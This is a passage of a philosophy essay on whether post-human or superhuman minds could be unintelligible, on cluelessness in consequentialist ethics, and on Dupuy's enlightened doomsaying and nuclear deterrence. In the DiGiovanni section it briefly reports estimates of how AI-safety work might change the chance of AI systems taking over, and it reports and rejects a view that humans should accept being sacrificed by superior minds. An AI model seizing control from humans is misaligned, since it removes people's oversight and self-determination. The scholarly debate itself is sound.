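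A defender of Negarestani might reply that members of a community interpret one another, so nobody outside it has to identify their practices. That may work for humans, whom we already recognise as thinkers. It helps less with a swarm of machines that respond only to one another, because we would need to know whether their responses were judgements or just physical effects. Roden is therefore right that the theory gives us no reliable way to set limits on post-human minds in advance. But an incomplete theory may still be true, and its incompleteness does not show that thinkers could exist without shared practices.

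Roden presents the remaining dispute as a conversation between two monsters from Greek myth. Scylla holds that some agents might be unrecognisable, so the concept of an agent covers more than we can identify. Charybdis finds this absurd, because a concept cannot cover something that nobody could apply it to. She concludes that to be an agent is to be recognisable as one. Roden thinks her position leaves us with little more than the claim that agents are whatever we call agents, which describes our habits, and these are a poor guide to a future without humans.

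Scylla is right that something could be an agent even if we can't recognise it as one today. The concept of a living thing covered bacteria before anyone had a microscope to see them. But people later recognised bacteria as alive because they could watch them feed and multiply, as other living things do. Charybdis has a stronger case against an agent that nobody could ever recognise, however much they learned, because it is hard to say what would make such a thing an agent.

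### Deutsch: whatever can be explained can be explained to us

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that any other being can, given enough time and memory. He compares the ability to explain with ways of writing numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, but ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number. Similarly, a computer with a few basic operations can carry out any calculation that a more advanced one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks humans crossed a threshold of this kind when they became able to create explanations.

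If Deutsch is right, Vinge's comparison between humans and dogs is misleading. Dogs never crossed the threshold, so more time would not help them understand an office. The difference between superhuman minds and ours would be more like the difference between a fast computer and a slow one, and we could use machines to make up for our lack of speed or memory. Deutsch argues that believing some things would remain beyond us however much help we had is like believing in the supernatural, because it posits a realm that we could never explain and about which we could say anything.

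The condition "given enough time and memory" can require far more of both than any person has. Suppose a superhuman mind justifies a decision with a proof a trillion lines long. Someone who read one line per second without sleeping would need about 32,000 years to finish it. A computer could check the proof, but the reader might not understand it in the usual sense. Mathematicians faced a smaller version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, so other mathematicians could follow the method without working through every case by hand.

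Deutsch's claim is more plausible if that counts as understanding. Its plausibility also depends on whom we mean by "us". If understanding a post-human required a memory a million times larger than ours, anyone who acquired one might be closer to the post-human than to us.

If the argument is sound, no intelligence is permanently alien to people and their descendants. A mind might still be alien to everyone alive when it first appears, and the argument sets no limit on how long understanding it might take.

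### McGinn: our minds may have fixed limits

The British philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human understanding has the kind of limit that Deutsch denies. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that thing. Monkeys are cognitively closed to electrons, and more time would not help them. Since human minds are also products of evolution, McGinn expects them to have their own limits.

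His main example is the way the brain produces consciousness. We find no brain cells when we examine our own sensations and thoughts, and scientists find no sensations when they examine a brain. Scientists can form new concepts to explain what they observe, but he thinks these will only describe more of the brain's physical workings and never explain how it produces experience. He believes there is a natural explanation, which a differently constructed mind might find easily. If this position is coherent, Deutsch is wrong to treat every permanent limit on human understanding as an appeal to the supernatural.

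Nagel agrees that we lack the concepts we need, and describes his position as close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism". In *Conceiving the impossible and the mind body problem*, he hopes that people will one day observe a working brain and understand that they are seeing, from the outside, what it is to taste chocolate. He admits that this is currently inconceivable.

The record of science doesn't settle who is right. Deutsch can point to many things that once baffled people and were later explained, but there may still be a limit that we haven't reached. Someone may also solve the problems McGinn can point to, even though they have resisted solution for centuries. McGinn can't give us a complete example of an explanation that no human could understand, because we would have to understand it to recognize it as an explanation.

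Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, a superhuman who solved the problem would be far from radically alien. We know that the missing explanation would connect the brain with experience, so we would know which question she had answered, although we couldn't follow the answer. A radically alien mind would have to be closed to us in all of its aims, thoughts and reasons.

### A mind can be intelligible but unpredictable

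The dispute becomes clearer if we distinguish being able to understand something eventually from being able to predict it now, since neither guarantees the other.

| | Predictable now | Unpredictable now |
|---|---|---|
| **Understandable eventually** | The next solar eclipse | Next century's discoveries in physics |
| **Never understandable** | For a dog, when its owner comes home from work | A radical alien |

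Deutsch thinks we could understand post-human minds but could not predict much of what they did. He accepts Popper's argument about future discoveries and applies it to post-humans too. They could explain their discoveries to us, but only after they had made them.

Deutsch therefore rejects estimates such as Rees's even odds that civilisation will survive this century. Our survival depends partly on knowledge that nobody has yet created, and he thinks we have no basis for assigning a probability to what people will do with it. This goes further than Popper's argument requires, because people can make rough forecasts without knowing what future discoveries will contain, as Tetlock's nuclear specialists did. But Deutsch's position is coherent, and it fits neither horn of the dilemma. He avoids the first by denying that we can judge how likely a catastrophe is, and the second because he thinks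 post-humans would explain things and solve problems as we do.

We could widen both horns of the dilemma to cover Deutsch's view. If uncertainty is graspable whenever our concepts tell us something, the future Deutsch describes is graspable, but it no longer follows that we can estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Radical uncertainty, the second horn, might also be temporary if we could acquire the concepts we lack.

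None of the arguments against radical aliens lets us predict what post-humans would do. The people who ran the Atlantic slave trade and the people who campaigned to abolish it all spoke translatable languages and could give reasons and recognise mistakes, and historians can explain what both groups did. Both groups therefore meet Davidson's, Negarestani's and Deutsch's conditions, although they did opposite things. If post-humans met the same conditions, we would still need evidence about their aims and circumstances to predict which group they would resemble.

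## What is left of ethical concern if the future is beyond our knowledge?

Nobody knows most of the consequences of their own acts, so people who want to do good already face this question on a small scale. Cluelessness means having no basis for judging which of two acts has the better consequences overall. Philosophers disagree about how often we are clueless, and their reasons are relevant to what ethical concern could remain if we knew nothing about our successors.

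### Lenman: consequences that nobody can trace

The British philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are clueless nearly all the time. In one of his examples, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Following MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, we can set out the argument roughly like this:

1. Acts that affect who is born usually have vast consequences that nobody can trace, because each new person does things and may have descendants.
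2. Many of the most important acts affect who is born, and so do a great many trivial ones.
3. Therefore, the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.
4. Consequentialism, the theory that acts are right or wrong only because of their consequences, requires us to judge them by the total.
5. Therefore, consequentialism cannot guide us.

In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) replies that this should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in a world outside their minds. His reply may protect the theory from refutation, but a theory can be right about what matters and still leave us with no idea what to do. The problem also affects other ethical theories, because any plausible one gives consequences some weight.

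### Greaves: when unknown consequences cancel out

Suppose you help an old lady across the road. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that this delays both of you by a few seconds, and then delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so your kindness may well change who is born. The number of people whose existence depends on your act will grow with each generation, so Greaves rejects J. J. C. Smart's view that consequences die away like ripples on a pond.

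The good and bad consequences are also unlikely to balance. Suppose helping brings a benefit of 1 and has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be a benefit of 1 or a harm of 1. The chance that these effects add up to exactly zero is less than 1 per cent, and their total will usually be a benefit or harm much larger than 1. Helping therefore has only about a 50.4 per cent chance of turning out for the best. But the later effects have an expected value of zero, so the expected value of helping is still 1. We can know which act has the higher expected value even though we have almost no idea which will turn out better.

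This calculation relies on the principle of insufficient reason to treat benefits and harms as equally likely. Lenman rejects the principle, and critics have long objected that it gives conflicting answers. If all we know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, we might give "red" a probability of one half, because the book will be either red or not red, or one tenth, because we can list ten colours. Greaves accepts that the principle fails in general, but thinks it works here because of a special symmetry. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exactly matching story in which not helping her does.

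Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. In what she calls complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen consequences will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Its evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save, but saving them also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

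If we represent a donor's uncertainty with a range of probabilities, giving will be better under some of them and keeping the money will be better under others. A lenient rule permits an act unless the same alternative is better under every probability in the range, so the donor may do either. A strict rule forbids an act if an alternative is better under even one probability, so it forbids both. Greaves thinks neither rule explains why the choice feels so uncomfortable, because if the two acts have the same status, the donor could simply pick one. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether giving is permissible. She also notes that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, yet most people manage to choose, so the donor's unease may have another source.

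Critics disagree about whether Greaves understates or overstates how clueless we are. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Burch-Brown (2014) is more hopeful in *Clues for Consequentialists*, arguing that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that we have good reason to follow them. This is plausible for acts people have done many times, such as vaccinating children, but it helps less with an act nobody has done before, such as creating a successor to humanity.

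### DiGiovanni: consequences that nobody has thought of

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni extends complex cluelessness to every decision an impartial altruist makes. Impartial altruists want to do the most good for everyone, however far away in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sums up his case roughly as follows:

1. To prefer one act because it does more good overall, we need some reason to think that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
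2. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our picture is always too coarse, because we have not thought of many possible consequences and can describe others only vaguely.
4. Therefore, impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to work that aims to stop AI systems from taking control away from humans. His wild guesses, as he calls them, are that such work could lower the chance of a future in which AI systems take over and settle space by up to 2 percentage points or, if it makes AI companies complacent, raise it by up to 1 point. He is also unsure that a future in which humans settle space would be better than one in which AI systems do, because some humans have frightening values too. Under his rule, one act is better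 than another only if it does better on every reasonable way of filling the gaps in our knowledge, and this work does not.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the consequences we haven't thought of cancel out, as they do with the old lady, because each newly discovered consequence should change what we expect of the others, and the ones people think of first may be a biased sample. For instance, people who like to intervene may notice more reasons for intervening. This rules out assuming that the consequences cancel exactly, but it doesn't show that the imbalance is large enough to reverse a decision, so the argument also needs the claim that our picture is extremely coarse.

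The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that we also overlook consequences in ordinary decisions, and we are presumably not clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that we understand the causes of something like a headache fairly well and have a record of success in treating it, while our ideas about how to improve the whole future have changed repeatedly. This distinction is sensible and fits the record of long-range forecasts, in which people can check predictions about nuclear tests but not about extinction. But people who are confident that human survival would be good, and that they know how to make it more likely, will still reject his third premise.

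Another response is to leave out the consequences we are clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops two ways of doing this. A donor who has no idea how bed nets will affect the year 3000 could decide whether to fund them based on the children they will protect. But she would be ignoring consequences that she thinks matter, and that may be much larger than the ones she counts. The dispute remains open. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays, but that the judges, who included him, did not award the largest prize.

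DiGiovanni's argument does not depend on radical uncertainty, since he knows what a takeover is and can describe how work to prevent one might backfire. If he is right, impartial altruists may have no guidance even when the future is graspable. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, so he does not conclude that nothing matters.

### A successor whose worth nobody knows

With bed nets, we at least know how to value the lives at stake. Suppose instead that we can either prevent or allow a post-human successor. Preventing it has a value of 0. If we allow it, we would lose human goods worth 1 unit, such as lives, friendships and works of art. The successor's own existence would also have some value, but we don't know how much, or whether it would be positive or negative.

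| How we treat the successor's own worth | Value of allowing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A symmetric probability with an average of 0 | −1 | Prevent it |
| Expectations ranging from −10 to +10 | Between −11 and +9 | None |
| Only human goods count | −1 | Prevent it |

If we use a symmetric probability, the known loss decides the matter, but only by a small margin. Suppose the known loss is 1 and the successor's worth would be either +10 or −10. With equal chances, the successor's average worth is 0, so allowing it is worth −1. If the chance of +10 is 56 per cent, the average is +1.2 and allowing it is worth +0.2. Raising the probability by six percentage points therefore reverses the verdict, and we have no evidence for deciding whether to raise it.

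The problem with the coloured books also arises here. If we divide the possibilities into "good" and "bad" and treat them as equally likely, we should prevent the successor. If we divide them into "bad", "good in a way we understand" and "good in a way we cannot envision", and give each a probability of one third, the successor's average worth is about +3.3 and we should allow it. Greaves's symmetry doesn't help, because only one of our options produces the successor, whereas either helping the old lady or leaving her might produce a dictator. We therefore have no matching stories that cancel out, and can't infer that the successor's average worth is zero.

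Even a range from −10 to +10 contains information. It implies that the successor's worth can be measured in the same units as friendships and works of art, and that its expected value is at most ten times the known loss. If its arrival destroyed 20 units of human goods, allowing it would be worth between −30 and −10, so we should prevent it. Under radical uncertainty we have no grounds for the limits of the range, so we could never know that the human loss was large enough to outweigh the successor's worth. We might not even know that the successor has a worth that can be measured on this scale.

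The last model avoids these problems by leaving out the successor's worth. We might do this because we believe that only humans matter, or because we are clueless about the successor and bracket its worth. Either choice is a moral decision about what to do with our uncertainty, not a way of measuring it, and needs its own defence.

We have to know even the loss of 1. A successor might destroy our cities, ignore us or cure our diseases, depending partly on its aims. If its aims are radically uncertain, we can't infer the loss from its arrival. The example assumes that we have learned about the loss in some other way, perhaps because people have to give up something to create the successor. Without that assumption, we can't use any of the three models.

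### Caring about what we would lose

If we know that humans would lose something, we may care about the loss without comparing it with what would replace it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended a view of this kind in *Humanity's End* (2010), where he argued against radical enhancement partly because values may be relative to a species. On this view, humans can reasonably prefer human experiences and relationships without claiming that post-human ones are worse. Similarly, people may mourn the disappearance of their native language without thinking that their grandchildren's language is inferior.

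This preference may be prejudice. The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, meaning that they treat it as an enemy because it is different. He thinks human values will also change enormously, so he sees no reason to fear future AI systems more than future humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes murder and you don't, you have reason to worry when Bob gains power. But we know how Bob is different, whereas under radical uncertainty we would know only that a successor was different from us, which is no reason to fear it.

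This point doesn't refute Agar's view, which doesn't depend on the successor being dangerous or inferior. But partiality has limits. A mother may save her own child before a stranger's, but she may not kill a thousand strangers to do it. If a successor's existence might matter as much as a thousand human lives, we can't use Agar's view to decide how far we may go to protect our own way of life without some estimate of the successor's worth. The view can justify sadness about what we would lose and perhaps modest efforts to keep it, but it gives much less support to preventing the successor at any cost.

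### Jonas: listening to the prophets of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason for caution that does not depend on preferring our own kind. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he proposed a "heuristics of fear". He thought we often discover what we value only when we imagine losing it, so we should imagine how technology might harm humanity. He argued that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are that high, we should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss.

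Jonas bases his rule on more than pessimism. He argues that evolution takes small steps and can survive its mistakes, while technology takes large steps that leave little time for correction. He also holds that people may gamble with what belongs to them, but nobody has the right to stake the existence of humanity, however attractive the prize. If one forecaster says that allowing the successor is worth −11 and another says +9, Jonas's rule favours prevention. The rule resembles maximin and some precautionary principles, but it rests mainly on a claim about what we owe to other people.

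Like strong precautionary principles, the rule gives no guidance if either choice might end in disaster. Someone might predict that a plague will kill everybody unless the successor exists to stop it. Jonas could answer that we should consider only prophecies with some basis in what we know about technology. His own examples, drugs and genetic changes that might alter human behaviour, had such a basis. But under radical uncertainty, no forecast about a successor has more basis than another. Jonas's rule therefore works only if the future is graspable, and then it may be a good guide when we have little evidence.

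His claim about gambling depends less on forecasts. A small group that created a successor without asking anyone would be deciding for everyone else, and people could object to that whether or not they expected things to go well. The objection would lose its force if everyone had consented, although future generations could not consent.

### Roden and Paul: judging a life before living it

Roden argues that postponing judgment until we know what post-humans are like leads to an ethical impasse. On his view, we can find out only by making them or becoming them, and by then we have made the decision the knowledge was supposed to guide. In his words, we "cannot deliberate on becoming posthuman without pre-empting our deliberation". We also cannot settle beforehand who should take part in the decision, since becoming post-human might change who has a right to a say.

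L. A. Paul found a similar problem in individual lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she imagined people who have the chance to become vampires. Friends who have already become vampires say it is wonderful, but the change also alters what a person enjoys and values. Those who are still human can't know what it would be like, and can't simply rely on their present preferences, because they might not keep them. Paul thought having a first child can be transformative in the same way. She suggested that people could choose by asking whether they want to discover a new kind of life, whatever it turns out to be like.

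A society could try to choose in this way, but the comparison has limits. A prospective parent can talk to many people who have had children, and will probably live to find out what parenthood is like. Nobody has yet become post-human in Roden's sense, and if post-humans replaced us, only they would find out what post-human life is like. Curiosity is a good reason to take risks with your own life, but a much weaker reason to take risks with everyone's.

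Making post-humans might not provide the judgment we were waiting for either. Carlsmith points out that nearly any being will be glad that it was created rather than someone with different values. Even beings that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented their creation. Post-humans' approval would therefore be weak evidence that we had chosen well. Carlsmith prefers to ask whether earlier people, after full reflection, would approve of their successors' values. He suggests that we might have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, and that Aristotle might then have approved of a world without it. We could apply this test to post-humans who could explain themselves to us, but not to radical aliens.

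Roden says the ideal basis for deciding whether to make post-humans is the knowledge we would have after making them. People usually have to decide with less. A parliament can vote against a war without knowing what that war would have been like, because it has some evidence about what wars do. Roden's impasse is therefore serious only if we have no such evidence about post-humans. Even then, failing to decide has a result, since humans will go on as they are if nobody makes post-humans. The impasse gives us no reason to prefer that result or to change it.

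### Goods and beings that we cannot imagine

Some philosophers think ignorance should make us more open to a successor, because it may have a kind of value that we have never encountered. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, asks whether some beings might matter more than humans do. They might if they had much more of something that already counts, such as happiness or rationality. But he notes that we don't usually give people greater moral standing for feeling joy and pain more intensely, which suggests that everyone above a certain threshold counts equally. A very happy post-human might then have the same moral standing as a human.

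More strangely, such beings might have a property, which he calls Z, that we lack and cannot conceive of. A sea turtle can feel pain but cannot understand a moral rule. If we matter more than turtles partly because we can follow moral rules, Z may likewise make these beings matter more than us. People who think moral standing depends on only one thing, such as the capacity for pleasure, can reject this. Those who think it depends on several things have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

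The argument makes it reasonable to allow for the possibility of Z, but it doesn't give us a reason to create beings that might have it. If there are goods we cannot conceive of, there may also be evils we cannot conceive of, and a successor might bring those instead. Moral standing is also different from the value of coming into existence. If a being with Z existed, its interests might deserve more weight than ours, but it doesn't follow that we would wrong anyone by never creating it. The possibility of Z therefore gives us a stronger reason to treat an existing post-human with care than to create one.

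In *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition*, Rakić and Katić (2025) ask whether minds beyond our understanding would be a risk or an opportunity, and consider four cases.

| | Morally inferior to us | Morally superior to us |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitively superior** | A serious threat | A threat or an opportunity |
| **Cognitively inferior** | Almost no danger | Harmless, and perhaps a good example |

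They think morally superior beings might protect us, as humans have gradually extended moral concern to slaves, women and animals. But they say that if such beings sacrificed us, and we knew we were morally inferior, we would have a duty to accept our demise. They hope it would be gradual and painless.

Moral superiority does not justify this conclusion. A saint has no right to kill a liar, and a being that sacrificed us merely to serve its own interests would be behaving badly. The classification also requires us to recognise that a being's conduct is moral and rank it above our own, which we could not do if its mind were incomprehensible to us. In a footnote, Rakić and Katić cite Agar's question of whether post-human values could be better or worse than ours in any sense that is not relative to a species. If not, nobody could place a post-human in the table.

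Rakić and Katić recommend that we pursue science and improve our minds and morals so that we can learn to perceive and understand such beings. That is reasonable if our ignorance is temporary. But their table gives no guidance about beings that would remain beyond us whatever we learned, and they think such beings probably exist.

### Which concerns survive?

Much depends on whether radical uncertainty covers only what post-humans think and want, or everything about the distant future.

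| Concern | If only post-human minds are radically uncertain | If the whole distant future is |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of what post-humans will choose to do | Removed | Removed |
| Hope that they will be better than us | Removed | Removed |
| Protecting human goods over the long term | Survives in part | Removed |
| Preventing harm in the near future | Survives | Survives |
| Honesty and consent in decisions we make now | Survives | Survives |

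Complete ignorance about post-humans is no better reason for fear than for hope. People may still feel either, much as they feel afraid in the dark, but they couldn't use the feeling to justify a policy.

Some of our concern to protect human goods survives, because some threats to them don't depend on what anyone wants. If post-humans needed energy and matter, they might compete with us for both. We could plan for that without understanding their aims, though we could not say whether they would leave us a share. If the whole distant future were radically uncertain, we could not even say that keeping books in a vault would help to preserve them for ever. We could still want them to last, but we could not act on that wish beyond the period we knew something about.

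If our ignorance might be temporary, we could postpone the successor for 50 years while people tried to develop the concepts they lacked. This would keep both options open, whereas creating it now might not. But we would have to know that postponing was possible and that the delay would not do great harm.

The concerns least affected by our ignorance of the future are about how we treat people now. Suppose a company plans to create a successor and lies to the public about it, takes people's land to build the machines and exposes its workers to poisonous fumes. We can object to all of this without knowing anything about post-humans. But if the company stopped lying, paid for the land, protected its workers and won everyone's consent, these objections would disappear. We would still have to decide whether to let the company go ahead, and if the successor were a radical alien, nothing we knew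 about it could help us decide.

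## Should a catastrophe be treated as certain to happen?

Dupuy thinks people often know enough to prevent a catastrophe but do nothing because they don't believe what they know. His remedy, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, is to treat a future catastrophe as certain so that people will take it seriously enough to prevent it. If he is right, our concern about a catastrophe should not depend on how likely we estimate it to be, even when the future is graspable.

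### Knowing without believing

Philosophers usually regard knowledge as a kind of belief, so it sounds contradictory to say that people know something without believing it. Dupuy seems to mean that they accept the evidence but can't take the danger seriously. He quotes the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that war with Germany had seemed to him before 1914 "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". When the war came, Bergson marvelled at how easily it had become real.

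In *Living with uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) give two examples from natural disasters. Flood damage in India kept increasing despite timely forecasts, because many people were indifferent to the warnings. In 1985, mudflows from the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz took many people by surprise, although scientists had assessed the risk accurately and tried hard to inform the public.

Under precautionary principles, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Dupuy (2013), in *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying*, replies that governments are held back by their failure to turn what they know into beliefs that would make them act, rather than by uncertainty. He argues that more research would not change this.

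But disbelief is only one possible explanation. A family may stay beside a river because they can't afford to move, or because the last three warnings were false alarms. A country that burns coal gets all the benefit of the electricity and suffers only a small part of the climate damage, so its government may believe every forecast and still burn coal. Making the catastrophe more vivid would do little to change either decision.

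### Is some uncertainty more than missing knowledge?

Dupuy also objects that precautionary principles treat uncertainty as a gap that research could fill. He says that learning more sometimes reveals unsuspected complications and leaves us less certain than before. He and Grinbaum give several reasons why some uncertainty will remain whatever we learn.

One reason is that natural systems can have tipping points, where a small extra disturbance causes a sudden, drastic change. Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that cost-benefit analysis is useless far from a tipping point, because nothing seems to go wrong, and meaningless close to it, because we must then avoid crossing it whatever we have to give up.

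Treating a catastrophe as certain goes too far. Suppose a lake stays clear until farmers have added a certain amount of fertiliser, then fills with algae. Scientists know only that the threshold is between 50 and 100 tonnes, and consider every amount in that range equally likely. If the lake is still clear at 60 tonnes, the next tonne has a 1 in 40 chance of ruining it. If it is still clear at 90 tonnes, the chance is 1 in 10. If the lake is worth 1,000 and each tonne of fertiliser is worth 30, the expected loss from the next tonne is 25 at 60 tonnes and 100 at 90. The farmers therefore have reason to stop well before 90 tonnes, even though they don't know where the threshold is. They would be much worse off if nobody had thought of the threshold, but that would be a case of unawareness.

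Technology provides another reason, because small early differences can grow. Suppose two kinds of video cassette sell equally well at first. If a few more people happen to buy one kind, shops will stock more films for it, which will persuade more people to buy it, until the other disappears. Someone who understood this process could have predicted at the start that one kind would win, but not which one.

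The reason most relevant to doomsaying is that forecasts can change what they forecast. If economists convinced everyone that share prices would collapse on 1 June, people would sell at once and prices would collapse before then. Climate forecasts can have a similar effect. Dupuy and Grinbaum note that scientists expected the planet to warm by 1.5 to 6 °C by 2100, and that half of this uncertainty was about which policies people would adopt. Those policies depend partly on what people expect to happen, so forecasters can't treat them as independent of the forecast.

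Dupuy and Grinbaum also cite a theorem by Thomas Breuer that an observer who belongs to a system can never have full information about its state. They conclude that society can't predict its own complete future with certainty. But this rules out only complete knowledge. A census official, for example, can still count a population that includes her.

### Projected time

We usually picture the future as a tree whose branches are the things that might happen, depending partly on what we do. Dupuy calls this picture "occurring time". On this view, someone who warns of a catastrophe describes a branch that we can still avoid. Dupuy thinks that this makes the catastrophe seem unreal, because we can always turn our attention to a more pleasant branch. He proposes a different picture, "projected time", which works like this:

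1. We treat the future as fixed, so that anything that is not going to happen is impossible.
2. When forecasters announce what will happen, people respond to the announcement.
3. Their response helps to cause what happens.
4. Therefore, a forecast is coherent only if people's response to it brings about the future it describes.

Suppose a radio station forecasts how many cars will cross a bridge. Without a forecast, 9,000 drivers would cross, but one driver stays away for every two cars in the forecast. If the station forecasts 8,000 cars, 4,000 drivers stay away and only 5,000 cross. If it forecasts 4,000, then 7,000 cross. Only a forecast of 6,000 comes true, because 3,000 drivers then stay away. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

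Dupuy's best example is the economic planning that Pierre Massé ran in France. The planners consulted widely and published a picture of the future attractive enough for people to want it and believable enough for them to act on it. If carmakers expect plenty of steel and steelmakers expect plenty of orders for cars, both may invest and so make both expectations come true.

In Dupuy's theory, we can influence the future even though it is fixed. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a study of the theory, explains how by separating what causes something from what it depends on. If someone writing in Ankara were in New York now, she could not have been in Ankara a second ago. In this sense, her earlier location depends on her present one, but her present location did not cause it. Similarly, in projected time we cause the future, but if the future were different, our present would have had to be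 different too.

This shows at most that projected time is consistent. It gives us no reason to think the future really is fixed, and Dupuy does not rely on its being fixed. According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, he thinks a theory of time need only be consistent and useful, much as a physicist may choose one geometry over another for convenience. We should therefore judge projected time by whether it would help us prevent catastrophes.

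### Can a successful prophecy of doom be true?

Dupuy likes a version of the story of Noah by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah dresses in mourning, and when people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, in a flood that will come tomorrow. That evening some of them come to help him build the ark, so that his prophecy will become false.

A prophecy like Noah's has no fixed point:

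| What the prophet announces | What people do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe will happen | They prevent it | No catastrophe |
| The catastrophe will not happen | They carry on as before | Catastrophe |

Both announcements turn out to be false. This is not a problem in occurring time, because Noah's prophecy was a warning about what would happen if nobody acted. But projected time has no unrealised possibilities, so a catastrophe that people prevent was never possible, and they had nothing to prevent.

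Dupuy answers by adding the condition "barring an accident" to his claim that the image of the future should be terrible and believable enough to make people prevent it. He gives the accident a very small weight, ε, and claims that this chance of failure is why the prophecy works with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, nothing in the future would frighten anyone. On his view, the fixed future contains both the catastrophe, as an accident, and its absence. He compares this to quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in two states at once.

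The meaning of ε is unclear. Dupuy denies that it is the chance of taking one branch instead of another, and he and Grinbaum deny that it is the objective probability of the catastrophe. An ordinary probability would solve the problem more simply. Suppose that the higher the announced chance of a catastrophe, the harder people work to prevent it. If forecasters announce 50 per cent, people do so much that the true chance is 2 per cent, and if they announce 2 per cent, people relax and the true chance is 50 per cent. If they announce 10 per cent, people do just enough to make the true chance 10 per cent. That forecast is a fixed point, and we can understand it without giving up the idea that the future branches. Dupuy could reply that people ignore a chance of 10 per cent, but that psychological claim would not show that time doesn't branch.

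### Nuclear deterrence

In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy (2023) applies his theory to nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. Suppose countries A and B both have nuclear weapons. If A seizes some of B's territory, A gains 10 and B loses 10. If B then launches its weapons, A will do the same and each will lose another 1,000. Once A has taken the territory, B loses 10 if it does nothing and 1,010 if it carries out its threat. If B's leaders are rational, they will do nothing. A's leaders can foresee this, so the threat does not deter them.

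Bryar (2024), in *MAD Thinking*, describes a second paradox in Dupuy's account. Deterrence has to work perfectly, because one failure could destroy both countries. But if it worked perfectly, nobody would ever carry out the threat, and the threat would stop being frightening.

Dupuy thinks that only "existential deterrence" avoids these problems. On this view, leaders don't need to make clever threats, because the weapons themselves make nuclear war look like a fate that any confrontation might bring about by accident. An essay in The Philosophical Salon describes a fixed future that contains both the war, which allows deterrence to work, and its absence, which means the two sides need not destroy each other.

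According to its publisher's summary, *The War That Must Not Occur* traces the paradoxes to occurring time and argues that they vanish in projected time. But the first paradox also vanishes if leaders can't fully control a crisis. Suppose that seizing the territory has a probability *p* of leading to nuclear war, whatever B's leaders intend. A's expected gain is 10 − 1,000*p*, so A should hold back if *p* is above 1 per cent. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a threat can deter in this way by leaving something to chance. His argument uses ordinary branching time and gives a clear meaning to the idea of an accidental war.

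The accident also makes deterrence dangerous in the long run, since even a small yearly risk of nuclear war builds up over decades. In a letter to the magazine Inference (2018), the nuclear weapons researcher Ward Wilson argues that deterrence works reasonably well but not well enough, because fallible people will eventually make it fail. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Fidel Castro urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if war seemed imminent, although the harm would have vastly outweighed any benefit.

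Dupuy, who opposes France's nuclear policy and belongs to a group that campaigns for disarmament, replied that Wilson had misunderstood him. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) argues that existential deterrence is the only way to keep nuclear threats partly rational, but that it is an ethical abomination. He also accepts that we may escape catastrophe for a very long time, but not forever. His opposition to deterrence answers the charge that he recommends it, but not the worry that his own solution requires a risk that will eventually end in catastrophe.

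Other experts question how well the theory fits the facts. In another letter to Inference, the French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais calls Dupuy's picture of deterrence too theoretical, partly obsolete and too pessimistic. M. V. Ramana, also in Inference, argues that the concept is flawed and that emphasising it makes a nuclear catastrophe more likely. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't prove that Dupuy's explanation for it is correct, since leaders may have held back for other reasons, or everyone may have been lucky.

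### Ongoing normative assessment

In *Living with Uncertainty*, a companion article about nanotechnology, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) turn the theory into a procedure they call ongoing normative assessment. Scientists, officials and the public repeatedly form an image of the future and revise it as they learn more and as their own actions change what is likely. The image may be optimistic, as in French economic planning. If it shows a catastrophe, it must be repulsive enough to make people want to prevent that future and credible enough to make them act. A prediction made very early is hard to believe, and by the time a very late one is made, nothing can be changed.

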